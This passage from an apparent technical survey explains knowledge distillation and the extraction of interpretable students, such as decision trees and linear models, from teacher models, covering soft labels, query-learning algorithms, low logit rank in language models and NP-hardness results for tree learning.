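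With full soft labels, the student needs to see an input only once, and it errs only on inputs it has never seen. If 999 of the 1,000 inputs each have a probability of one in a million, the unseen inputs have a total probability of about 0.04%.

Soft labels give no advantage if the teacher always returns the same label for the same input, because one sampled label then reveals everything.

### A loss function that counts probabilities twice

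The usual way to train a classifier is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up $-\log \pi(a_i|s_i)$, where $\pi(a_i|s_i)$ is the student's probability for the label $a_i$ on input $s_i$. If the student also knows the teacher's probability $\pi^*(a_i|s_i)$ for the sampled label, it seems natural to use that probability as a weight:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \pi^*(a_i|s_i)\,\log \pi(a_i|s_i)$$

Zhao and Zhu prove that this loss generally leads to the wrong student, however large the sample. Likely labels appear more often in the sample, so weighting each label by its probability counts that probability twice. Suppose the teacher gives an applicant a 10% risk of default. "Default" makes up 10% of the sampled labels and has weight 0.1, for a total of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, while "repay" has a total of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The student learns a risk of $0.01/(0.01 + 0.81)$, or about 1.2%.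 The loss is harmless only if, on every input, the teacher either gives all labels the same probability or is certain of one.

Zhao and Zhu replace it with the squared difference between the log-probabilities:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\,[\log \pi(a_i|s_i) - \log \pi^*(a_i|s_i)]^2$$

This is zero exactly when the student matches the teacher's probability for every label in the sample. A frequent label contributes more terms, but every term is smallest when the student matches the teacher, so the frequencies don't affect which student is best. The proof covers only students whose table entries can all be set freely. A small tree must give many applicants the same probability, so it can't make every term zero, and the frequencies then affect which tree is best.

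### Exact recovery of a linear teacher

A table is useless to a bank with $2^{960}$ possible applications, because it contains no information about applications outside the sample. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, study a student that can generalise. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers with $d$ features, and the teacher's soft label for an applicant $x$ is

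$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_* \cdot x}}$$

where $w_*$ is the teacher's list of weights. Since $\ln(y/(1-y)) = w_* \cdot x$, each soft label gives a linear equation for the weights. For example, suppose there are two features, and the teacher returns 73.1% for an applicant with features $(1, 2)$ and 88.1% for one with features $(3, 1)$. The equations are $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and $3w_1 + w_2 = 2$, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.2.

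The teacher's probabilities on $d$ linearly independent examples determine all $d$ of its weights, and $d$ random examples from a distribution with a density are linearly independent with probability one. Phuong and Lampert prove that gradient descent started from zero, with infinitely small steps, finds these weights. Thirty applicants are therefore enough to perfectly copy a linear teacher with thirty features. Yes-or-no answers for the same applicants would show only which side of the decision boundary each one is on.

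With fewer than $d$ examples, many sets of weights fit the soft labels perfectly. Each training step adds a combination of the examples to the student's weights, so the student ends up with the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the examples span. If the student trains only on the applicant with features $(1, 2)$, its weights are 0.2 and 0.4. It gives that applicant the same probability as the teacher does, but it refuses an applicant with features $(1, -1)$, whom the teacher approves.

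Another example can never increase the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. Phuong and Lampert use this to bound the fidelity error. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that the line through the origin and a random example makes an angle of at least $\theta$ with the line along the teacher's weights. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the expected fidelity error with $n < d$ examples is at most

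$$p(\beta) + p(90^\circ - \beta)^n$$

The first term covers test examples near the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to the weights. The second is the chance that no training example makes an angle smaller than $90^\circ - \beta$ with the teacher's weights. If at least one does, so do the student's weights. A test example within $\beta$ of the teacher's weights is then less than 90 degrees from the student's, so both models approve it. The same argument works for refusals.

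If $p(\beta) = 0$, meaning that no examples lie near the boundary, and $p(90^\circ - \beta) = 0.5$, then ten training examples bring the expected error below 0.1%, even with a million features. But high-dimensional data often lie close to the boundary. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, fewer than one example in ten million makes an angle below 80 degrees with the weights, so the bound is useless for small samples.

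The student here is no simpler than the teacher. If a bank's network is not linear, its soft labels generally give equations that no linear student can satisfy all at once, so the best linear student is only an approximation.

### Less noise, but also the teacher's mistakes

Soft labels can also bring a student's predictions closer to the truth. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains this as a trade-off between variance and bias.

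Suppose every applicant in a group has a 20% risk of default, and a student predicts exactly that. Its log loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ for an applicant who defaults and $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ for one who repays, so its expected loss is 0.50. If a bank measures the average loss on the repayment records of 100 applicants, that average has a standard deviation of 0.055, because the number of defaults varies by chance. If a teacher supplies the true 20% as a soft label, every applicant contributes 0.50, and the average no longer varies.

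A training loss is generally noisy because the sample contains only some of the possible inputs and because the same input can have different labels. Replacing the labels with their true probabilities removes the second source of noise. Menon and colleagues prove that this never increases the variance of the loss, and leaves it unchanged only if, for each input, all the labels that can occur give the same loss. This happens, for example, when every input has only one possible label.

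A real teacher's probabilities are partly wrong, and more data do not remove this error. If the teacher puts the risk at 10% instead of 20%, the measured loss is 0.36 for any number of applicants. Repayment records are noisy but right on average, so in a large enough sample they give a better estimate. In this example, they have the lower mean squared error once the number of applicants exceeds

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

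where $p$ is the true risk and $b$ is the teacher's error. For a teacher that says 10%, that is 16 applicants, and for one that says 19%, it is 1,600.

Menon and colleagues prove a general bound with the same two parts. One is a variance that shrinks as the sample grows, and the other depends on the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. They point out that the bound may be loose and is not a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that a teacher with poor probabilities must harm the student.

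The trade-off could explain why a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers classified more photographs correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable. The 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also evaluates teachers by the quality of their probabilities.

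A student that is meant only to explain the network should still copy its poor probabilities, including any overconfidence.

### Faster training towards the same student

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) report in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* that soft labels speed up training without changing its final result. They study generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, where the student sees only some of the teacher's features. They train the student by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example.

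Suppose half of a group of applicants have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk, but the student can't tell the two halves apart. Its best prediction is 20% for everyone. With repayment records as labels (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the squared difference between this prediction and the label is 0.16 on average. With the true risks as soft labels, it is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The student arrives at 20% either way, but with soft labels it needs about a sixteenth as many examples for the same precision.

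The difference of 0.15 is the variance in repayment that remains when all the teacher's features are known. Xie and colleagues prove that the advantage of soft labels grows with this variance and vanishes if the features determine the outcome. Their theorem assumes that the teacher gives the true expected outcome for every input.

Soft labels also lead to the same student as the original labels if the teacher and the student learn from one fixed data set. Once a generalised linear model of this kind is fitted, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with each of its features, so replacing the original labels with its predictions doesn't change the best weights for a subset of those features. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to have this property, so copying one can make a linear student worse, as in Eshbaugh's medical-cost example.

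Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, obtain a similar result for students that can represent the true probabilities exactly. When such a student predicts the correct 20%, a soft label of 20% leaves its parameters unchanged, but a repayment record always pushes the prediction up or down. With a constant step size, training on repayment records therefore keeps the parameters fluctuating around the best values. As the teacher's probabilities become noisier, the benefit of using them shrinks and eventually disappears.

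Their analysis also assumes that the loss changes smoothly and that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. In experiments, they used Bayesian teachers, which take into account many plausible settings of their weights and so tend to give better probabilities. Students of these teachers were up to 4.27% more accurate than students of ordinary teachers. A small tree will usually violate the main assumption, because it can't represent the true probabilities.

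Menon and colleagues say that soft labels improve generalisation, while Xie and colleagues say that they only speed up training. Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the data. If every training step uses a new example, faster training means reaching the same accuracy with fewer examples. On a fixed data set, Xie and colleagues' teacher was trained on the same examples as the student, so its probabilities contain no additional information. Menon and colleagues' ideal teacher, by contrast, outputs the true probabilities.

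### What a teacher cannot add

Better labels don't reduce approximation error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, show this for linear regression with a single pass through the data, where both models build their features from a common set. They divide the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on from the teacher, and error from the student's own training. A strong teacher's labels let the student learn weak patterns that noise in the original labels would hide. A student can also filter out some of a weak teacher's noise and become more accurate than its teacher. But it can't learn anything outside its own features. For example, the best linear student of the earlier teacher $x^2$ stays flat however precise the labels are.

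Distillation can amplify a teacher's mistake. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which shrinks them towards zero. Suppose the true weight is 1 and an excessive penalty shrinks the teacher's weight to 0.6. A student with the same penalty shrinks it again, to 0.36. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Moniri and Hassani that a student trained only on the predictions of such an over-penalised teacher can't improve on the teacher.

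Dang and colleagues address this by combining the two models' predictions. In the example, 2.67 times the teacher's prediction minus 1.67 times the student's gives the correct weight of 1. They prove that the best combination predicts better than the teacher for almost every pair of penalties when the numbers of examples and features are large and grow in proportion. However, the bank needs some true labels to find the right combination, and with fixed penalties, more unlabelled data can make the predictions worse. The combination still includes the teacher, so it doesn't help a bank that wants to replace an unreadable network.

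Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, bound the student's generalisation gap, which is its loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. They assume that the teacher's gap rarely strays far from its average, at least as rarely as a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\text{student}} \le \mathrm{gap}_{\text{teacher}} + \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

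where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's training data and resulting model differ in distribution from the teacher's. For a loss between 0 and 1, if replacing one of the $n$ training examples changes the teacher's loss on any input by at most $1/n$, the bound holds with $\sigma = 1.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples and $K = 50$, the extra term is 0.15.

Li and He also prove a lower bound under another condition on the teacher's gap. It implies that if the teacher generalises badly, the student can do much better only if $K$ is large.

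These bounds give little information about readable students. $K$ is finite only if the teacher's training could also have produced the student. A neural network with smooth outputs never computes the same function as a decision tree, whose output jumps at each threshold, so for a tree $K$ is infinite. In Li and He's linear example, the student's weights are a simplified version of the teacher's with noise added, and the noise keeps $K$ finite. The part of $K$ that comes from the simplification grows in proportion to $n$, which cancels the fall in $\sigma$, so the extra term doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

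### Low logit rank in language models

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different texts of 20 tokens, so no student can store the next-token probabilities for each one. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a regularity that could allow a much smaller description.

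They arrange the model's outputs in a matrix. Each row is a history (the beginning of a text). Each column pairs a future (a possible continuation) with one candidate for the token after it. Each entry is that candidate's logit after the history and the future, defined here as its log-probability minus the average log-probability of all tokens.

The matrix has rank $d$ if every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows. For example, the row for one history might equal 0.7 times the row for a second plus 0.3 times the row for a third. Someone who knows these weights can query the model on only the second and third histories and work out how it would continue the first. Golowich and colleagues generated coherent text this way, using histories that were unrelated to the one being continued or even nonsensical.

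A model with logit rank $d$ is equivalent to one that summarises the text so far in a vector of $d$ numbers. For each new token, the equivalent model multiplies this vector by a matrix specific to that token and its position, then applies a linear function to the result to get the next logits.

Real language models have this structure only approximately. Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025) that an algorithm can still learn such a model if the approximation is good enough. The algorithm submits texts of its choice and receives the logits for every possible next token. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

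For each position in a text, the algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and a list of test futures. It draws texts from the teacher and, for each one, looks for a weighted sum of the basis histories' logits that matches the text's logits on the test futures. It then checks these sums on other futures. If a sum fails on one of them, the algorithm adds that future to its list and starts again. When the rank is $d$, $d$ numbers describe each future, and a failure reveals a direction in $d$-dimensional space that the test futures had missed. This can happen only about $d$ times per position, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of queries stays polynomial.

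The weights could grow exponentially if the algorithm updated them one token at a time. With 100 basis histories, each update could multiply their size by 100, so 20 tokens could multiply it by $10^{40}$. The algorithm avoids this by solving for the weights at all positions together, with a limit on their size.

Sampled text alone is not enough for efficient learning. Even models of rank two can encode noisy parity, the problem of finding which bits determine a parity when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem. Logits reveal differences that almost never appear in samples. Suppose one history gives two tokens the logits 40 and 0, and another gives them 40 and 20. The model practically always outputs the first token in both cases. But if a weighted sum multiplies these logits by $1/40$, the first token's probability becomes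 73% for the first history and 62% for the second.

The theorem requires the average error of the best rank-$d$ approximation to be at most $1/d^C$ for some large constant $C$, which is a much better approximation than Golowich and colleagues have measured. In the open model OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures, the error fell only like $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by 37%, and halving the error requires raising the rank about a thousandfold. The experiments support the idea of low logit rank, but they don't show that the guarantee applies to real models.

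Golowich and colleagues used a simplified version of the algorithm to learn a student of rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The student produced partly coherent text, including a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". It is compact compared with a table of all possible texts, but a person can't read it. In the equivalent form with a hidden summary, it represents the text so far as 4,000 unlabelled numbers and has a matrix of 16 million entries for each token at every position. The basis histories don't explain the model's behaviour either, since even nonsensical texts can serve as a basis.

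## How hard is it to compute a small decision tree from the teacher's answers?

Querying the teacher can produce a readable student, but the computing time depends heavily on the kind of student and the population of inputs. If the teacher depends on only five of a million features, a few hundred queries are enough to write it out in full. But finding the smallest accurate decision tree for an arbitrary population is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

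In what follows, the teacher takes $d$ yes-or-no features, and the size $s$ of a tree is its number of leaves.

### Teachers that depend on a few features

Suppose a network takes a million features, but its answer depends on only five of them. Given two inputs that get different answers, we can find one of the five by binary search. We change the first input to match the second on half of the features where they differ, then query the result. The new input's answer must differ from that of at least one of the original inputs, and those two inputs differ on only about half as many features as the original pair. We repeat the step with this new pair. After at most 20 queries, the two inputs differ in a single feature, which must be one of the five.

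To find another relevant feature, the distiller needs two inputs that agree on the relevant features already found but get different answers from the teacher. It can draw a random input, then keep the features already found and redraw the rest. If the teacher is a junta on $k$ features and at least one is still missing, the two inputs get different answers with probability at least $2^{-k}$, or 1/32 for five features. Finding all five therefore takes on average at most 320 queries to obtain the pairs and 100 for the binary searches. Another 32 queries fill in the answer for every combination of the five features. In general, the binary searches take about $k \log_2 d$ queries, and the rest takes on the order of $k2^k$ queries, which does not depend on $d$. Boix-Adserà uses an earlier query-learning result to turn a network that has learned a junta into an explicit description of that junta.

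The same task is much harder with random examples. If the teacher computes the parity of its five features, its answer is statistically independent of any four of them, so no pattern appears until all five are considered together, and there are about $8 \times 10^{27}$ possible sets of five. When every example follows the parity exactly, each one gives a linear equation, and solving the equations identifies the five features. But if the teacher departs from the parity on some inputs, the equations contradict one another. Researchers believe that the computing time then grows like $d$ to a power proportional to $k$, an assumption that *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) uses to prove its lower bounds.

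### Recovering the function without the tree

A decision tree with $2^k$ leaves can compute the parity of $k$ features. Learning trees of size $s$ from noisy random examples is therefore at least as hard as learning parities of $\log_2 s$ features, which suggests a computing time of about $d^{\log s}$. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm takes time $d^{O(\log s)}$ for any distribution if the teacher computes a tree of size $s$ exactly.

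Their algorithm measures a tree's complexity by its rank. A leaf has rank 0. A question's rank is the higher of its two branches' ranks, or one more than their rank if they are equal. A tree of size $s$ has rank at most $\log_2 s$. In any tree of rank $r$, at least one branch of the first question has rank at most $r - 1$. The algorithm tries each feature until it finds a split where a tree of rank $r - 1$ can fit the examples on one side. It keeps this split and continues on the other side with rank $r$. It never has to undo the split, because a tree that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them.

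However, a low-rank tree can still be very large. A teacher with 16 leaves has rank at most 4, but with 100 features a tree of rank 4 can have about 4.1 million leaves. In 1989 Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed finding smaller trees as their first open problem. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) reports no progress on it since then for learning from random examples.

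Queries make it easy to recover the teacher's function, but the efficient algorithms don't return it as a tree. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, cite a polynomial-time method by Feldman that exactly learns the function computed by a tree of depth $h$ over $d$ features with about $2^{2h} \log d$ queries. For depth 4 and 1,000 features, that is about 2,550 queries, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Such algorithms return polynomials or nested logical formulas, and converting these into a small tree can be the hard part.

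### Greedy trees and the XOR problem

Most software, including C4.5, CART and TREPAN, grows a tree from the top, one split at a time. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) describes the common method. An impurity function measures how mixed the answers at a leaf are, and the algorithm chooses the split that lowers the average impurity most. CART uses the Gini impurity, $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" answers. If half of all applicants are approved, the impurity is 1. Splitting them into two equal groups with approval rates of 80% and 20% lowers it to 0.64, a gain of 0.36.

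Now suppose the teacher approves an applicant if exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true, and another 98 features are irrelevant. This function is called XOR, and a tree with four leaves computes it. If each feature is independently true with probability 1/2, the teacher approves half of the applicants. It also approves half of those with $x_1$ true and half of those with $x_1$ false, so the gain from splitting on $x_1$ is zero, as it is for the 98 irrelevant features.

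Because no feature has any gain, the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. If it picks $x_1$, splitting on $x_2$ then has a gain of 1 and completes the tree. Otherwise the same problem recurs in both halves of the data. When ties break at random, a depth-4 tree has $x_1$ or $x_2$ among the first three questions on only 6% of its paths, so it agrees with the teacher on about 53% of inputs. Blanc and colleagues note that a greedy algorithm may grow a tree with on the order of $2^d$ leaves before it does any better than guessing.

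No other impurity function helps, since the share of approvals is the same before and after the split. TREPAN's extra queries don't help either, because they only make the estimate of a zero gain more precise. The algorithm could evaluate all 4,950 pairs of splits here, but it would then fail on the parity of three features.

### Splitting on influence

With queries, an algorithm can estimate each feature's influence by flipping the feature and seeing how often the answer changes. In the XOR example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have influence 1 and the others have influence 0, so a greedy algorithm that splits on the most influential feature finds the four-leaf tree immediately.

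Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analyse this method for uniformly random inputs. The algorithm gives each leaf a score, which is the share of inputs that reach it times the largest influence of any feature among those inputs. It splits the leaf with the highest score and repeats until the fidelity error is at most $\epsilon$. If some tree of size $s$ computes the teacher exactly, the greedy tree has size at most

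$$s^{O(\log(s/\epsilon)\,\log(1/\epsilon))}$$

A shorter argument gives a slightly weaker bound. It uses the total influence of all features within each leaf, averaged over the leaves and weighted by their shares of inputs. This average starts at no more than $\log_2 s$, because flipping a feature changes the answer only if the teacher's tree tests that feature, and a tree of size $s$ tests at most $\log_2 s$ features on average. Each split lowers the average by exactly the score of the leaf being split.

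These scores can't be too small. By the theorem that every decision tree has an influential variable, as long as the error exceeds $\epsilon$, the best of $j$ leaves has a score of at least $2\epsilon/(j \log_2 s)$. After $J$ splits, the scores add up to at least

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\log_2 s}\left(1 + \frac12 + \cdots + \frac1J\right)$$

This cannot exceed $\log_2 s$, and the sum in brackets is at least $\ln(J+1)$, so the tree has at most $e^{(\log_2 s)^2/(2\epsilon)}$ leaves.

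*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to independent features that need not be evenly distributed, and gives explicit constants. For a teacher with 16 leaves, all at depth 4, and an allowed error of 10%, the bound on the size of the computed tree is about $9 \times 10^{22}$ leaves. A bank with thirty yes-or-no features has only about a billion possible inputs, and a tree never needs more leaves than there are inputs, so the bound doesn't help the bank. The theorem is useful only for describing how the tree's size grows as the teacher becomes more complicated.

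Splitting on the most influential feature can also be a poor choice. Suppose the teacher computes the parity of ten features $y_1, \ldots, y_{10}$, unless two flags are both true, in which case it computes the parity of ten other features. A tree that splits on the flags first needs 3,072 leaves. But each $y_i$ has influence 3/4, since it matters unless both flags are true, while each flag has influence 1/4. The greedy algorithm splits on all ten $y_i$ first, and then has to handle the flags and the other ten features separately at each of the resulting 1,024 leaves. It needs over 600,000 leaves to reach an error of 5%, and about a million for an exact tree.

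Blanc, Lange and Tan construct teachers of size $s$ for which the greedy tree has at least $s^{\tilde\Omega(\log s)}$ leaves, where the tilde hides smaller factors, so the dependence on $s$ in their upper bound is nearly the best possible. If the tree must match the teacher exactly, the greedy tree can even be exponentially larger than the smallest one.

### Monotone teachers

Impurity fails on XOR because raising $x_1$ can change the answer in either direction. In a monotone teacher, raising a given feature can change the answer in only one direction. For example, a loan model is monotone in income if a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. When the teacher is monotone, the influence of a yes-or-no feature equals, up to sign, the difference between the approval rates with and without it. An algorithm can estimate that difference from random examples, without queries.

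The size bound also improves for a monotone teacher. Blanc, Lange and Tan prove that if the teacher has size $s$, splitting on influence gives a tree of size at most $s^{O(\sqrt{\log s}/\epsilon)}$. Fiat and Pechyony conjectured in 2004 that greedy trees for monotone functions are close to the smallest possible, and Lee suggested in 2009 the weaker conjecture that their size is polynomial in $s$ and $1/\epsilon$. Both conjectures are false, because for some monotone teachers every impurity-based algorithm builds a tree of size at least $s^{\tilde\Omega((\log s)^{1/4})}$.

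Their 2020 paper doesn't assume that a small tree computes the teacher exactly, which makes it more relevant to a bank. For any monotone teacher and evenly distributed yes-or-no features, standard greedy algorithms such as CART build a tree whose error is within $\epsilon$ of that of the best tree of size $s$, if the tree may grow to size $s^{\tilde O((\log s)/\epsilon^2)}$. A similar result covers numerical features with any distributions, but the features must still be independent, and age and years in the same job are not.

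These algorithms sometimes need the extra size. The 2020 paper gives monotone teachers for which some tree of size $s$ has an error of at most 1%, yet a greedy tree still has an error of at least 49% after growing to $s^{\tilde\Omega(\log s)}$ leaves. So if a bank gets a poor result from CART, a good small tree may still exist, even if the bank's network is monotone.

### Trying more than one split

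For shallow trees, an algorithm can try every split instead of choosing greedily. The best way to continue a path depends only on the answers collected so far, not on the order of the questions, so the algorithm can solve each case once and reuse the result. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are only 438,480 ways to choose four features and their values, so a computer can easily find the depth-4 tree that best fits a sample, whatever population the sample comes from. With 1,000 features, the number rises to about $6.6 \times 10^{11}$.

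Mehta and Raghavan used this approach in 2002 for uniformly random inputs and trees of size $s$. A leaf at depth $h$ receives a fraction $2^{-h}$ of such inputs, so all leaves deeper than $\log_2(s/\epsilon)$ together receive at most a fraction $\epsilon$. The algorithm can therefore cut the tree off at that depth and change its output on at most that fraction of inputs. For a fixed error, the algorithm takes time $d^{O(\log s)}$.

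Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, reduce the number of splits to try. They prove that one can prune any tree, with little loss of accuracy, so that every remaining question has high influence. The algorithm therefore needs to try only the most influential features at each node, whose number is a power of $\log s$. With 1,000 features, a path of ten questions has about $10^{30}$ possible sequences. If ten candidates per node were enough, there would be $10^{10}$.

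The algorithm also works for agnostic distillation, with trees of size $s$ as the student class. The table compares the methods for a fixed error and a teacher that computes a tree of size $s$ exactly.

| Inputs | Access to the teacher | Size of the returned tree | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| any distribution | random examples | up to $d^{O(\log s)}$ | $d^{O(\log s)}$ |
| uniform | random examples | $s$ | $d^{O(\log s)}$ |
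| uniform | queries, most influential feature only | $s^{O(\log s)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot s^{O(\log s)}$ |
| uniform | queries, several influential features | $s$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$ |
| any distribution | queries | $s$ | $2^{O(d)}$ |

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problem*, ask whether an algorithm that can make queries can run in fully polynomial time when the inputs are uniform. They point out that a slightly stronger version of their result would be enough, for example one that let the algorithm choose the questions for about $\log\log s$ levels of the tree at once from a short list. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still used the 2021 algorithm as its starting point.

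### Why an arbitrary population makes the problem NP-hard

For queries and any distribution, the last row of the table, the running time is exponential in the number of features. Koch and colleagues prove that finding a tree of the true size is NP-hard here, even if the tree may disagree with the teacher on a small fixed fraction of inputs. The problem stays hard when the algorithm has a full description of the teacher and the population, and even when the teacher is itself a decision tree that is larger than necessary. Access to a network's weights therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general. Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees avoids this difficulty by assuming that the network's activations contain the tree's intermediate features.

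The proof starts from vertex cover, an NP-hard problem. Given a map of junctions and roads, the task is to choose as few junctions as possible so that every road has a chosen junction on at least one end. Koch and colleagues turn the map into a teacher with one yes-or-no feature per junction, which records whether that junction is marked. The teacher outputs "yes" only if the marked junctions are exactly the two ends of a road.

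A tree can compute this by testing the junctions in a cover one by one. If none is marked, the answer is "no", because every road has an end in the cover. If one is marked, the tree then only checks whether exactly one other junction is marked and a road connects the two. A smaller cover gives a smaller tree, so anyone who could find the smallest tree would learn the size of the smallest cover.

Earlier hardness proofs, for random examples, built the solution to the hard problem into the teacher, so queries would reveal it. Koch and colleagues avoid this with a teacher that depends only on the map, so anyone can answer queries about it without knowing a cover.

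One gap remains. Even if every exact tree is large, a small tree might be right on almost all inputs. Koch and colleagues close this gap with hardness distillation, which finds a small set of inputs that already forces a tree to be large. On a map with $d$ junctions and $m$ roads, the following $1 + d + m$ inputs are enough:

- the input with no marks, where the teacher outputs "no"
- the $d$ inputs with one marked junction, where it also outputs "no"
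- the $m$ inputs that mark the two ends of a road, where it outputs "yes"

In a tree that gets all of these right, the input with no marks follows a path to a "no" leaf. This path must test at least one end of every road, because otherwise the input that marks an untested road would reach the same leaf and wrongly get a "no". The junctions tested on the path therefore form a cover. An input that marks only one of these junctions leaves the path where that junction is tested and ends at its own "no" leaf. Each of the $m$ roads also needs its own "yes" leaf, because the tree has to test both ends of a road to tell it from a single marked junction. If the smallest cover has $k$ junctions, the tree has more than $k + m$ leaves.

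For 100 junctions and 150 roads, this set has 251 inputs. If the population is made up equally of these 251 inputs, a tree with an error below 1/251 must get all of them right, so it must be large. But if all $2^{100}$ inputs are equally likely, the same teacher outputs "yes" with probability about $10^{-28}$, and a single-leaf tree that always outputs "no" is almost always right.

The proof also requires that one can tell from the size of the smallest tree whether the map has a small cover. The tree built from a cover of $k$ junctions can have up to $k + m + md$ leaves. For a cover of 50 junctions this upper bound is 15,200, but the lower bound for a map that needs 60 junctions is only 210, so the bounds don't separate the two maps. Koch and colleagues therefore add features to the teacher that multiply $k + m$ in both bounds but leave $md$ unchanged. With a multiplier of 2,000, the map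 with the smaller cover has a tree of at most 415,000 leaves, and the other map needs at least 420,000. A further step extends the result from very small errors to a fixed error.

A difference of about 1% leaves open whether an algorithm could quickly find a tree of twice the smallest size. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) prove that this is NP-hard, as it is for any constant factor. They apply the teacher to several separate inputs and take the parity of the answers. A tree for the combined teacher must compute every answer, so the sizes multiply, and so do the ratios between them. If the original ratio is 420,000 to 415,000, 58 copies are enough to raise it to 2. The difficult part is proving that trees that make some mistakes must also grow this much. The proof allows less error as the factor increases.

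These results concern how computing time grows with the size of the problem. A bank can still find the best depth-4 tree over thirty yes-or-no features by exhaustive search.

### What the 2026 disproof of a major hypothesis changes

Some lower bounds for tree learning relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than the difficulty of NP-hard problems. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their models had disproved it. OpenAI published its proof, and the proof checker Lean verified a version with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního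 času*.

The new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't affect the NP-hardness results for trees. As Root.cz explains, it still takes more than polynomial time. But in 2023 Koch and colleagues also concluded that a subexponential algorithm for finding the smallest tree was unlikely, because it would give a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability. OpenAI's computer-checked proof gives such an algorithm for 3-SAT, so this is no longer a reason to think a subexponential tree algorithm is unlikely.

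The disproof also weakens the case that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is close to optimal for random examples. Two of the stronger results assumed the hypothesis, according to the 2024 paper's summary. Under that assumption, they rule out efficient algorithms even when the returned tree may be much larger than the teacher's. Moakhar and colleagues cite one of them as a limit on algorithms with queries, although it applies only to random examples. A lower bound from 1994 needs no such assumption. It shows that algorithms that use only averages over random examples, as greedy tree builders do, need at least $d^{\Omega(\log s)}$ of these averages.

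### Checking that the guarantee applies

The fast query algorithms assume uniformly random inputs, and a bank may not know whether its applicants are close enough to uniform for the guarantee to hold. In testable learning, the algorithm has to check this. It must either return a student that meets the guarantee or reject the population, and it may not reject a population that is uniform.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives an algorithm of this kind that returns a decision tree. It takes time $(d/\epsilon)^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$, so adding the check loses most of the speedup from queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* explains why a much faster algorithm is unlikely. If noisy parities are as hard to learn as researchers believe, any testable agnostic learner for a class that includes parities of $k$ features needs time $d^{\Omega(k)}$, even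 with queries. Trees of size $s$ include parities of $\log_2 s$ features, so a testable agnostic learner for them needs time $d^{\Omega(\log s)}$.

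## Does access to the teacher's internal activations make extraction easier?

A bank's engineers can record their network's activations as well as its answers. Boix-Adserà proves that using the activations can make extracting a decision tree much faster if the network computes a small tree and weighted sums of its activations reveal the tree's intermediate steps. His algorithm recovered small random trees almost perfectly from networks trained on artificial data. However, research on language models suggests that the condition on the activations holds only for some concepts.

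### What the activations must contain

Suppose the network uses three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a salary ($x_1$), has never missed a payment ($x_2$) and has a guarantor ($x_3$). It approves salaried applicants who have never missed a payment, and unsalaried applicants who have a guarantor. A tree can compute this by splitting on salary first, then on missed payments for salaried applicants and on the guarantor for unsalaried ones.

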